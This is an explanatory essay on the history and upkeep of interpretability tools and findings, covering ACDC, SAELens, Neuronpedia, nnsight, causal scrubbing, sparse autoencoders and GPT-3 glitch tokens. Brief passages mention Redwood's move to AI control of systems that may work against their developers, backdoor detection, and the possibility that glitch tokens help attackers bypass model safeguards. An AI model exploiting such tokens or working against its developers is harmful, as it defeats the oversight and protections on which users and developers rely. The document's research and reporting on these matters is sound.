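The original method didn't work well on language models. Step 4 of the procedure fails on text because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make the word "cat" slightly more like "dog" and still have a word. Researchers therefore usually collect real passages that strongly activate a neuron and look for a common theme. Many neurons in language models also respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers began to use sparse autoencoders.

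The idea of a circuit carried over much better. In Anthropic's best-known example, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Tracing which features contributed to the answer gives a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". This is the same sort of claim as saying that a car detector is built from wheel and window detectors. To check either claim, other researchers need a tool that finds the path and a page for each feature.

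Anthropic released such a tool, circuit-tracer, in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing*, two temporary researchers on its Fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed it with two mentors from the company, and a small nonprofit called Decode Research built the web version. Hanna kept working on the tool, though software from a fellowship is at obvious risk of neglect. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) reports that he and Zheng Zhao extended it to work with features trained by Meta's researchers.

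Some people who work on language models still read Distill's articles. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long survey of the field, cites both the feature-visualisation article and a later Distill article on GoogLeNet's early layers.

### Four later tools

ACDC, SAELens, Neuronpedia and nnsight are all tools for studying language models, and each has a different arrangement for looking after it.

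| Tool | Original authors | Maintainer now | Latest release or update | Funding | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Arthur Conmy and four co-authors | Unclear | Code released with a 2023 paper | Unclear | Its authors, as individuals |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom, later with David Chanin and others | David Chanin | Version 6.20.1 in October 2025; a new benchmark by April 2026 | Donations to Decode Research | A nonprofit with one main developer |
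| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | Johnny Lin | New data in November 2026 | Long-Term Future Fund for one year; donations | A nonprofit, though the code is in Lin's own account |
| nnsight | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, David Bau and colleagues | Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | In use on Neuronpedia in January 2026 | US National Science Foundation | A university project |

#### ACDC

Before ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), researchers found circuits in language models by hand, which could take months. Conmy, Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated one part of that work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

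ACDC treats the model as a graph, in which parts such as attention heads are the nodes and the connections between them are the edges. It needs a prompt that brings out the behaviour under study and an altered prompt that doesn't. It works backwards from the output, one edge at a time, replacing the value passing along each edge with the value from the altered prompt. If this moves the model's predictions away from the originals by less than a threshold *τ* that the user sets, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

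ACDC's developers tested it on a task where GPT-2 has to complete a span of years with a year later than the first. Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which the earlier work had found, and recovered all five kinds of component in the circuit.

Running the model again for each edge is slow, and it takes longer for larger models. Later in 2023, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy published a faster method, edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of replacing an edge's value *e* with the altered value *e′* as (*e′* − *e*) · ∂*L*/∂*e*, where *L* measures how the output changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every edge. Although these are only estimates, the method recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. ACDC's code remains in Conmy's personal GitHub account,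 and rerunning it would probably require an old version of TransformerLens, which it was built on. There is little reason to update the code, because Conmy helped develop the method that replaced it.

#### SAELens

SAELens is a library for training and using sparse autoencoders. It began as code that Bloom wrote for himself after he moved on from TransformerLens. The README by Bloom and Chanin (2024), in *SAELens*, places the code in Bloom's personal account and lists the two of them as maintainers. The current documentation by Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *SAELens*, links to a repository owned by Decode Research and also credits Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong.

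Chanin now develops it. The handover was smoother than the one from Bloom to Meyer at TransformerLens because Chanin was already a co-maintainer. Moving the code out of a personal account also meant that not every administrative change needed Bloom's permission.

The project moves quickly. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists two versions on consecutive days in October 2025. The first added a new kind of autoencoder, in code that its contributor described as "clauded", meaning written with Anthropic's Claude. The second only fixed the settings for publishing the package. By April 2026, Lin and colleagues reported, Chanin had also added a benchmark of 16,000 artificial features. Because he made the features himself, he can score each autoencoder design against the correct answers, which nobody has for a real language model.

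#### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia does for language models roughly what Microscope did for image models. Each feature has its own linkable page, which shows the text that activates it most strongly and a short description. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 as a game in which players explained what neurons did. His first grant covered three months, and he paid some of the bills himself.

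Lin then turned Neuronpedia into a platform for researchers who study sparse autoencoders. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, the Long-Term Future Fund funded a year of work, with Lin working full-time and Bloom helping to decide what to build. In *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, an appeal for more money on Manifund from about this time, Lin said he was doing all the programming, design, testing, support and fundraising, and working more than 70 hours a week.

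In March 2025, Lin made Neuronpedia's code and about four terabytes of data public (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Anyone with enough computing power could therefore rebuild the site if he stopped running it, which was never as easy with Microscope. The project still depends more on Lin than on anyone else. In April 2026, ecosyste.ms listed the code under his personal account, with 72 open issues.

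Lin has more help now. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same organisation runs Neuronpedia and SAELens, and its donation page, *Decode*, raises money for both. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have worked with Lin to put their research on Neuronpedia. This doesn't guarantee him a salary, but it gives three large companies a reason to notice if the site goes down.

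Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, has posts from August 2026 on a new program for running models and from November on 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Those neurons come with 1.3 million explanations from the community, so the site has returned to the aim of Lin's game on a far larger scale.

#### nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The largest open language models are too big for most researchers' computers. nnsight is a Python library that lets researchers experiment on these models remotely. A researcher writes code specifying which activations to read or change, and nnsight sends those instructions to a server where the model is already loaded. The server runs them and returns only the results the researcher asked for. The same code can also run a smaller model locally.

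The servers belong to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project at Northeastern University in Boston funded by the US National Science Foundation. David Bau, a professor there, leads the project, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman is nnsight's main developer. NDIF has staff, machines and a formal duty to serve outside researchers, which none of the other three tools had at the start.

Chanin and colleagues reported that Neuronpedia uses nnsight to run several large models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The January 2026 version of circuit-tracer also uses nnsight, which lets it work with any model in Hugging Face's `transformers` if someone writes a short file describing the model's parts. Clément Dumas wrote nnterp, an nnsight add-on that gives the parts of different models the same names. If nnsight's developers stopped work, several other projects would have to replace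 it.

Public funding doesn't remove that risk, because research grants also end. If NDIF lost its funding, nnsight would still run on a researcher's own machine, but people without large machines would lose access to the biggest models when its servers shut down.

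## Causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders: two results whose authors moved on

In late 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published causal scrubbing, a way to test whether someone's explanation of a neural network is right. In mid-December of that year, three people at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, described sparse autoencoders in an unfinished report. Redwood gave up interpretability within months, and Conjecture did little more with autoencoders. Few people outside Redwood ever ran causal scrubbing, but other researchers made autoencoders one of the most popular methods in the field and built tools for them, including SAELens and Neuronpedia.

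### How causal scrubbing works

Researchers often test an explanation of a model by disabling the parts that they think matter and checking that the model gets worse. In 2022 each paper did this in its own way, so it was hard to compare one explanation with another. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed one procedure that turns an explanation into a test and gives it a score:

1. Draw the model as a graph of computations. Draw the hypothesis as a smaller graph that shows which parts of the model matter and what information each of them carries.
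2. Choose an input at random as the reference.
3. Start at the model's output and work backwards. If a part matters under the hypothesis, find another input that agrees with the reference on the information the part carries, and use the part's activation from that input. If a part doesn't matter, use its activation from any input at all.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into each part that matters, back to the start of the model.
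5. Repeat this for many references, average the model's performance, and compare it with that of the untouched model.

If the hypothesis is right, the swaps remove nothing the model needs, and its performance should hold up.

In one of Redwood's illustrations, a model receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C doesn't matter. Take (5, 6, 7) as the reference input. A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. B's can come from (1, 9, 2) and C's from (2, 3, 0). The model is now running on a mixture of three inputs, and its output should still be yes if the hypothesis is right.

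Suppose the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the model always answers correctly, and a researcher has overlooked B. Because the researcher's hypothesis leaves B out, B's activation can come from any input. In 60% of cases the first number is above 3, and the model is still right. In the other 40% the answer depends on the second number, but B's activation now reflects a random digit, which gives the correct answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Overall the model is right in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 80.8% of cases.

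That looks better than it is, because "yes" is the correct answer 84% of the time. The model's answers would match even a shuffled answer key in 73.1% of cases. Redwood's scale puts the shuffled result at 0% and the original model at 100%, so this hypothesis scores (80.8 − 73.1) / (100 − 73.1), or about 29%, though it has half of the mechanism right. (Redwood applied the scale to the model's loss, the error that training minimises, not to its accuracy.)

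Many earlier studies set a part's activation to zero or to its average instead of swapping in a real one. Redwood objected that this puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so performance may drop because the state is unusual, not because information is missing. A swapped activation is a normal input for the rest of the model but no longer has any connection to the correct answer.

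### What Redwood's tests found

Redwood first tested an explanation it had already worked out by other methods, of how a small model decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its researchers had traced the decision to three attention heads, which move information between tokens. Two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and begins with an opening one. The third checks that the nesting depth never drops below zero.

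This account of the three heads scored 88% when the researchers added their claims about what the first two heads read from the input, 84% when they added their claims about the third instead, and 72% with all the claims included. The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific because each added claim allows more swaps. The full version can mix activations from 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood concluded that the explanation was reasonable but subtly wrong in several places.

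The second test was of induction, probably the best-known mechanism in language models. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, a model that uses induction predicts "Potter". In the simplest account, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head uses those marks to find what followed "Harry" last time. That account recovered only 35% of the performance on a two-layer model, with text chosen so that induction would often help.

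Redwood's researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the second head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and draw on more of the first layer's output. They also accounted separately for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The score rose to 86%. The researchers believed that reaching such a precise hypothesis would have been much harder without the procedure.

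They also listed ways a bad hypothesis can pass. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part of the model detects. A model may also have a rule of thumb that other parts suppress when it doesn't apply. A researcher who leaves out those parts will overestimate how much the rule contributes, and the score will be too high. The swaps also have to come from real data, and there may be only one text on the web with a given name in exactly the right positions.

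### Why Redwood stopped

When Redwood published causal scrubbing, it expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work and had already planned a training programme around it. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, invited applications by 8 November for REMIX, a month-long programme in the winter of 2022–23. Participants were to explain behaviours of language models and check their explanations with causal scrubbing.

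Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's eight authors, lost confidence while REMIX was running. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that he spent a week's break in the programme alone in the classroom, asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and grew more sceptical the longer he thought about it. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, had become pessimistic even before REMIX. He says the published papers had led them to believe researchers understood models much better than they actually did.

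Redwood Research went through the possible uses of interpretability and, for almost every one, found an easier route that didn't need a detailed explanation of the model. In early 2023 they tried ideas related to causal scrubbing on detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, but simple methods worked better. Later that year they moved to AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its developers. Two or three people worked on their first control paper for about four months.

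Shlegeris also doubted the scores themselves. In a comment on the original post some months after it came out, he said he had made a substantial mistake in thinking he knew what the percentages meant. He couldn't say whether a middling score meant that an explanation was mostly right with small gaps or too incomplete to be useful. In the bracket and number examples, an explanation that covers half the mechanism can score 29%, and one that is "subtly incorrect" in several ways can score 72%.

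In a later review, Shlegeris described causal scrubbing's main contribution as negative results about interpretability. He wrote that these results had led Redwood to stop working on interpretability a few months later, and that he was glad they had. By then he thought that nobody had produced, or would be able to produce, a highly faithful explanation of anything in a model larger than a toy, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed important to him. He still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure available.

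Redwood dropped the work because of what it found. The organisation survived, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt stayed to work on AI control, though several of the method's other authors later moved to other organisations.

### What remains of causal scrubbing

Shlegeris gave three reasons why so few people built on the method. It is moderately annoying to implement, it makes researchers' explanations look bad, and the field doesn't put much effort into checking whether its explanations are faithful. Another commenter replied that they had used it to check a published account of how a small model does modular arithmetic, which had held up quite well, and that two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Shlegeris agreed that there had been some uses.

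Redwood was slow to release its code. When a reader asked for an open-source version, someone replied that Redwood hoped to release one within weeks, and another reader wrote a limited version in a weekend. Redwood eventually published its software, with teaching material from REMIX, but one of its researchers advised people to write their own because the in-house software would probably be more trouble than it was worth. The commenter who checked the arithmetic model had written their own code.

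Parts of the method survive in simpler tools, including ACDC, an automated circuit finder derived from it. According to an appendix to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ACDC tests many small causal-scrubbing hypotheses in which each connection either matters or doesn't, with no claim about what information it carries. This restriction keeps the computation manageable, because full causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes another simplification, developed in 2023 by a group led by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, one of causal scrubbing's original authors. This version also dropped the requirement to explain each part.

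Theorists are still interested in causal scrubbing. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) fits it into a general mathematical account of interpretability methods, though with some difficulty, because causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, not only those outside the proposed circuit. The final version of the paper was published in a journal in 2025. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) repeats the warning about correlated features, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) still cites the original post.

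In 2026, people cite causal scrubbing but seldom run it, though nobody has refuted it. The tools that grew out of it are used to identify which parts of a model matter, which is easier than testing whether a full explanation of those parts is right.

### The sparse autoencoder report

In its report, Conjecture tried to deal with superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is possible because few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

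To undo the overlap, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge trained a second network on the first one's activations. An encoder turns a list of activations *x*, with *h* numbers in it, into a longer list of coefficients:

*c* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*W* and *b* are learned, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations as *Dc*. Each column of *D* is one learned feature, and each coefficient in *c* gives the strength of that feature. The columns together are the dictionary. Training minimises this loss:

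*L* = (1/*h*) ‖*x* − *Dc*‖² + (*α*/*J*) Σ|*c*ⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the size of the *J* coefficients, and *α* sets its weight. The autoencoder uses many features for every input if *α* is too low, and too few or none if *α* is too high.

A commenter used a one-number example to show that the penalty can make an autoencoder's guesses too small. Suppose an autoencoder with one feature has to rebuild the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess. A guess of 2 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, but a guess of 1.5 gives a lower loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. Sharkey expected trained autoencoders to have the same bias, and said people had seen it in practice.

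The team began with artificial data, where it knew the true features. It created 512 random feature directions in a 256-dimensional space, combined about five of them at a time, trained autoencoders on the mixtures, and measured how closely the learned features matched the true ones. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) reported that the method recovered nearly all of the true features when *α* was between about 0.03 and 0.3. A dictionary up to eight times too large worked almost as well if *α* was also increased. These results surprised the team, since an autoencoder could in principle reconstruct the mixtures well from the wrong features.

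On a real model the results were much weaker. The team used a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters and looked for indirect signs of success, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same features. Mostly they did not. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity never rose above about 0.4. All 102,400 features in the largest dictionary were used, which suggested that the model might have more than 100,000 features. The team warned that, if so, interpreting a large model this way might cost more than training it.

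Sharkey later listed his regrets about the report. He thought it was a mistake to divide the penalty by the number of features *J*, because doubling the size of the dictionary then halved the penalty on each unit of coefficient, which made good settings harder to find. He strongly suspected that the team hadn't trained the autoencoders for the language model long enough. He wished he had not given the figure of 100,000, since many readers took it more seriously than he had intended.

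### From the interim report to Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The report opened with a warning that it wasn't a polished product. The researchers published it early so that others could start extracting features as soon as possible, and they did little further work on the project at Conjecture. The April 2023 follow-up, *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, is a set of slides on a much smaller language model, where the results looked more like those on artificial data. The researchers explained that they hadn't had much time for the project.

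Others did have the time, and in June 2023 two posts reported replications, one on artificial data and one on small language models. In July another claimed to have found over 600 features with a single clear meaning. Sharkey, who by then had co-founded Apollo Research, another safety organisation, supervised the project that turned the method into a conference paper. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) found that the learned features were easier to interpret than neurons or the directions that other standard methods produce. The method also pinpointed the features behind a particular task more precisely. Sharkey recalls that it was probably Logan Smith, a co-author, who noticed the mistake in the penalty.

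Anthropic published its own paper in October 2023, a few weeks after the first version of that one. Its researchers trained autoencoders on eight billion activation samples from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 features. They noted that others had investigated the approach independently. Both groups were responding to Anthropic's earlier work on superposition, and sparse coding goes back to vision research in the 1990s.

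Anthropic would therefore very likely have developed the method without Conjecture. Sharkey himself estimated that the report saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. This weakens the contrast with causal scrubbing, because sparse autoencoders' later success owes a lot to a large company that was already interested in the problem.

Doubts about autoencoders grew as more people used them. Sharkey thought the features were probably too fine-grained and might not be the ones the network uses. He also pointed out that a list of features doesn't explain how they interact. A post from March 2024 reported that autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 board features in a model trained on the game Othello.

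*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raised a more basic objection. It reported on autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features looked about as interpretable as those from trained models, and the usual measures of quality were broadly similar. An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence of something the model learned, since some of the structure may come from the text the model reads.

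In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in autoencoders, announced that it would give them lower priority. In its tests on detecting harmful requests, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations (probes) did better than classifiers built on autoencoder features. The team still considered autoencoders useful for getting a first impression of a model, but no longer expected them to reveal the true units a model computes with.

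By the end of the year the team had changed its approach more broadly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team would stop aiming for a complete understanding of models and choose tasks on which it could measure progress towards a safety goal. One of his examples was a study at Anthropic in which adding a direction to a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. Redwood's researchers had reached a similar conclusion in early 2023, in both cases after simple alternatives had outperformed the team's methods.

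Some researchers argue that autoencoders can be useful even if they give only a rough picture of a model. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. A researcher can find the features related to gender and switch them off, without needing data in which gender and profession are unrelated. That is an advantage, though simply deleting the gendered words also worked well on this task.

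Sparse autoencoders are still widely used in 2026, and SAELens, the main open library for them, has an active maintainer. Fewer researchers now hope the method will produce a complete list of what a model knows. Most use it to suggest hypotheses, which they check with other methods.

### Why only one of them spread

The effort each method required explains part of the difference. The main obstacle to using causal scrubbing was the hypothesis, a detailed account of what each part of a model does. Working one out by hand might take months, and few existed. The code was a smaller obstacle, since the reader mentioned earlier wrote a version in a weekend. An autoencoder needs no hypothesis. Conjecture's team stored about 15 million lists of activations for one layer of its small model, which took up some 8 gigabytes, and a newcomer could do the same on rented hardware.

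The result without public code was the one that spread, so dependence on in-house software doesn't explain the difference. Redwood released its code and teaching material, although late and without much enthusiasm. Conjecture's team released no code with its report and promised it only for a final version that the team might never publish, but the method was simple enough for others to rebuild from the description.

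The kind of answer each method gives probably mattered more. A researcher who applied causal scrubbing to a good explanation might get a score of 35% without knowing clearly what it meant. One who trained an autoencoder got thousands of features to look through, and some of them were bound to be interesting. But the experiments on random models suggest that an autoencoder yields encouraging results whether or not the network has learned anything. The popularity of autoencoders is therefore poor evidence that they were the better result, and causal scrubbing may have been neglected partly because it correctly showed that explanations were incomplete.

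Both methods had newcomers, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. Hoagy Cunningham, whom most people associate with the 2023 autoencoder paper, was in the MATS mentoring programme, where Sharkey supervised the project after leaving Conjecture. Redwood had a group of newcomers learning causal scrubbing in REMIX, but the people teaching them were losing faith in the research as they taught it. By the time the participants could have continued the work, Redwood was looking for something else to work on.

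## Glitch tokens: a finding tied to models that were withdrawn

Other researchers could rebuild Conjecture's autoencoders from a written description because they had open models to train them on. A few weeks after Conjecture's work, in January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, participants in the MATS mentoring programme in London, found strings of text that OpenAI's GPT-3 could not repeat. The underlying fault exists in many models, and researchers still study it. Some of the strings also called up strange, consistent associations in GPT-3, but this half of the finding was harder to follow up because GPT-3 ran only on OpenAI's and Microsoft's servers, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models a year later.

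### A search for prompts

A language model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. GPT-2, GPT-3 and the open model GPT-J share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Rumbelow wanted to adapt feature visualisation from images to text by finding the prompt that makes a chosen word as likely as possible to come next. Words can't be changed gradually, so she and Watkins adjusted the prompt's embeddings instead, and kept pulling them back towards the embeddings of real tokens.

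To see how far neighbouring embeddings shared a meaning, they grouped the tokens with k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. They expected the token closest to each centre to be typical of its cluster, but they kept getting the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The leading space is part of the token.) These tokens lie near the average of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from that average, while most tokens are about 1 away.

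*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that ChatGPT treated the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins then tested the entire vocabulary by asking davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to repeat each token. They set the temperature to 0, which should make a model give the same answer every time. A program compared the replies with the originals and flagged a few thousand suspect tokens. The researchers asked ChatGPT to copy these out in lists of 50, and 374 tokens failed again.

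About 241 of the 374 tokens were ordinary fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "ysics", which came back as "physics". The other 133 or so were much odder. The reply to "StreamerBot" was "You're a jerk", and other tokens produced evasions such as "I can't hear you." Some replies varied even at temperature 0, which the researchers put down to rounding errors when several answers scored almost equally.

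They suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from text scraped from the web and then trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. A string common in the scraped text could be almost absent from the training data, so the model would have a token for it but almost no training on it.

The strings' origins fit this account. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a later post in the series, traced " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" to the usernames of two Bitcoin developers. Others came from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. Willison writes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the token may come from a member who posted there 163,477 times. Another group came from garbled files connected with a Japanese mobile game. Another researcher found these files in the public part of the text used to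 build the vocabulary.

### Land and Bartolo's detection method

Rumbelow and Watkins had no good reason why undertrained tokens should sit near the average, and in the largest GPT-2 model they tended to be as far from it as possible. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, replaced this clue with a method that works across models. Both worked at Cohere, a company that develops language models. Their method has three steps:

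1. Turn each token into text and convert the text back into tokens. Set aside any token that doesn't return, since ordinary input can never produce it, and any that represents only part of a character.
2. Score the remaining tokens by their embeddings, and pick the 2% that look least trained.
3. Put these candidates into repetitive prompts that would lead the model to repeat a normal token. Confirm a token as undertrained if its probability stays below 1% in all of them.

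The score in the second step depends on how developers train the model. Many use weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step. Embeddings of tokens that appear in the training text also get updates that counteract the shrinking, but embeddings of absent tokens only shrink. At 0.01% shrinkage per step, the embedding of a token that never appeared would have less than 1% of its original length after 50,000 steps (0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.007). A very short embedding is therefore a sign that the token may have been absent from the training text.

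Some models use the same table to read tokens and to predict them, and for these Land and Bartolo needed a different score. Training pushes down the predicted probability of every token that doesn't come next, so tokens that never come next all get much the same push and end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo took some tokens known to be unused, averaged their embeddings to get a vector *u*, and scored each token's embedding *e* by its cosine distance from *u*:

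1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

A score near zero means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose developers shared how often each token occurred in its training text. The scores followed those counts closely, even for common tokens. Running the third step on almost the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 undertrained tokens, and testing only the 2% of tokens flagged as suspicious found more than 90% of them.

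Across the models they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely undertrained. The differences between models support the original explanation:

| Model | Where its vocabulary came from | Confirmed, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training text | 10 of 993 |
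| OLMo v1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX, with small changes | 178 of 993 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary, extended | 2,450 of 2,966 |

Developers who borrow a vocabulary and train on different text get more undertrained tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" tested as undertrained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. StarCoder2, a programming model with public data, gave more direct evidence. Several of its strangest tokens came from a single file containing solutions to a Wordle game sorted by dialect.

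The method needs a model's weights, so for closed models Land and Bartolo chose likely strings from related vocabularies and asked each model to repeat them. All of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these strings. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary with new faults, including tokens that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Glitch tokens can disrupt software that passes outside text to a model, and attackers may be able to use them to bypass the model's safeguards.

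Other researchers have since proposed more methods, and *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises three of them. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of glitch tokens among the embeddings. GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's prediction of the next token most uncertain, and its developers presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. *GlitchPatch* (2026), from October, proposes a repair that splits the troublesome text into different tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

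This half of the finding has held up without further work from Rumbelow and Watkins. They had described the fault clearly enough for others to look for it, and many models had it.

### What " petertodd" called up in GPT-3

Undertraining explains why a token might cause erratic output, but Watkins doubted that it could explain why one token would repeatedly cause the same kind. When asked to repeat " petertodd" immediately, davinci-instruct-beta spelled out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023), Watkins reported hundreds of further experiments with the token and asked readers not to connect the results with any real person of that name.

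In one set of experiments, he asked the same model 250 times which character from a given body of stories was most closely related to the token. For the Bible, the answer was Satan 75 times and Judas Iscariot 22 times. For *Doctor Who*, it was the Master, the hero's arch-enemy, 151 times. The common answers were not all villains, since Jar Jar Binks, a comic character, came second for *Star Wars*.

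A later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, gave gentler associations and often changed the subject. Watkins asked it for a poem about " petertodd" 2,000 times, and 1,042 of the poems mentioned " Leilan", another glitch token, from a mobile game. Only 12 mentioned " petertodd". The Leilan poems often described a moon goddess.

He also ran controls. When he asked text-davinci-003 what you get if you cross " petertodd" with language, about 35% of the answers mentioned AI, compared with about 4% for an invented name, "petertogg", and 6% for " gmaxwell", the other Bitcoin developer's username. So neither the wording of the question nor a link with cryptocurrency accounts for most of the references to AI. These controls don't show where the villains came from.

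Watkins hypothesized that GPT-3 had learned broad character types, such as a destructive trickster and a mother goddess, and represented each as a direction among its embeddings, and that the barely trained embeddings of " petertodd" and " Leilan" happened to point in those directions. He called this idea vague and admitted that he might be seeing patterns that weren't there. A more ordinary possibility is that the model had seen a little text around the " petertodd" username, much of it from online arguments. A researcher would want to examine GPT-3's embeddings to choose between these explanations, but OpenAI did not make them available even while customers could use the models.

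### How the models were withdrawn

On 14 February 2023, within days of publication, ChatGPT stopped having trouble with the known glitch tokens. Watkins at first thought OpenAI had patched it, but later thought it more likely that OpenAI had switched ChatGPT to a newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The new vocabulary probably splits " petertodd" into the ordinary fragments " pet", "erto" and "dd". After the change, ChatGPT wrote bland verse praising a Bitcoin developer.

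GPT-3 was still available, but it had changed. In early 2023, one token made of question marks and hyphens had produced the same obscene insult every time. When Watkins repeated the experiment that December, davinci-instruct-beta returned the string correctly in 97 of 100 attempts and the insult in 3. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), he concludes that OpenAI must have trained the model further, though he couldn't think why it would. At least one person online had already suggested that he and Rumbelow had made up their results, and a sceptic who tried this prompt in December would probably have seen nothing odd.

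OpenAI withdrew the models on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists all three that Watkins had used most: davinci (the original GPT-3), davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who already had text-davinci-003 running on its cloud service could keep it until 14 June. OpenAI's suggested replacements did not work for this research. Watkins ran his " Leilan" prompts on GPT-3.5 models soon after the shutdown, and the character lost its coherence, as one would expect from models with a different vocabulary.

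Researchers can no longer run new prompts or controls on the models that showed these associations. They also can't find out why text-davinci-003 so often replaced " petertodd" with " Leilan". In the last weeks before the model was withdrawn, Watkins tried 4,608 variations of the request and recorded the five most likely next tokens each time, the most that OpenAI's interface would show. This gave him better statistics but didn't explain the replacement.

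This work ended because OpenAI withdrew GPT-3, not because Watkins lacked money or interest. The Long-Term Future Fund was supporting him, and he kept going until the model's final hours. A longer grant couldn't have kept GPT-3 running, because only OpenAI could do that. OpenAI was phasing out the old interface and had better models to sell, so it had ordinary commercial reasons for the withdrawal. Nobody has refuted the associations or replaced them with a better result, so they are orphaned in the sense used here. How much was lost is less certain, since the most interesting interpretation was also the most speculative.

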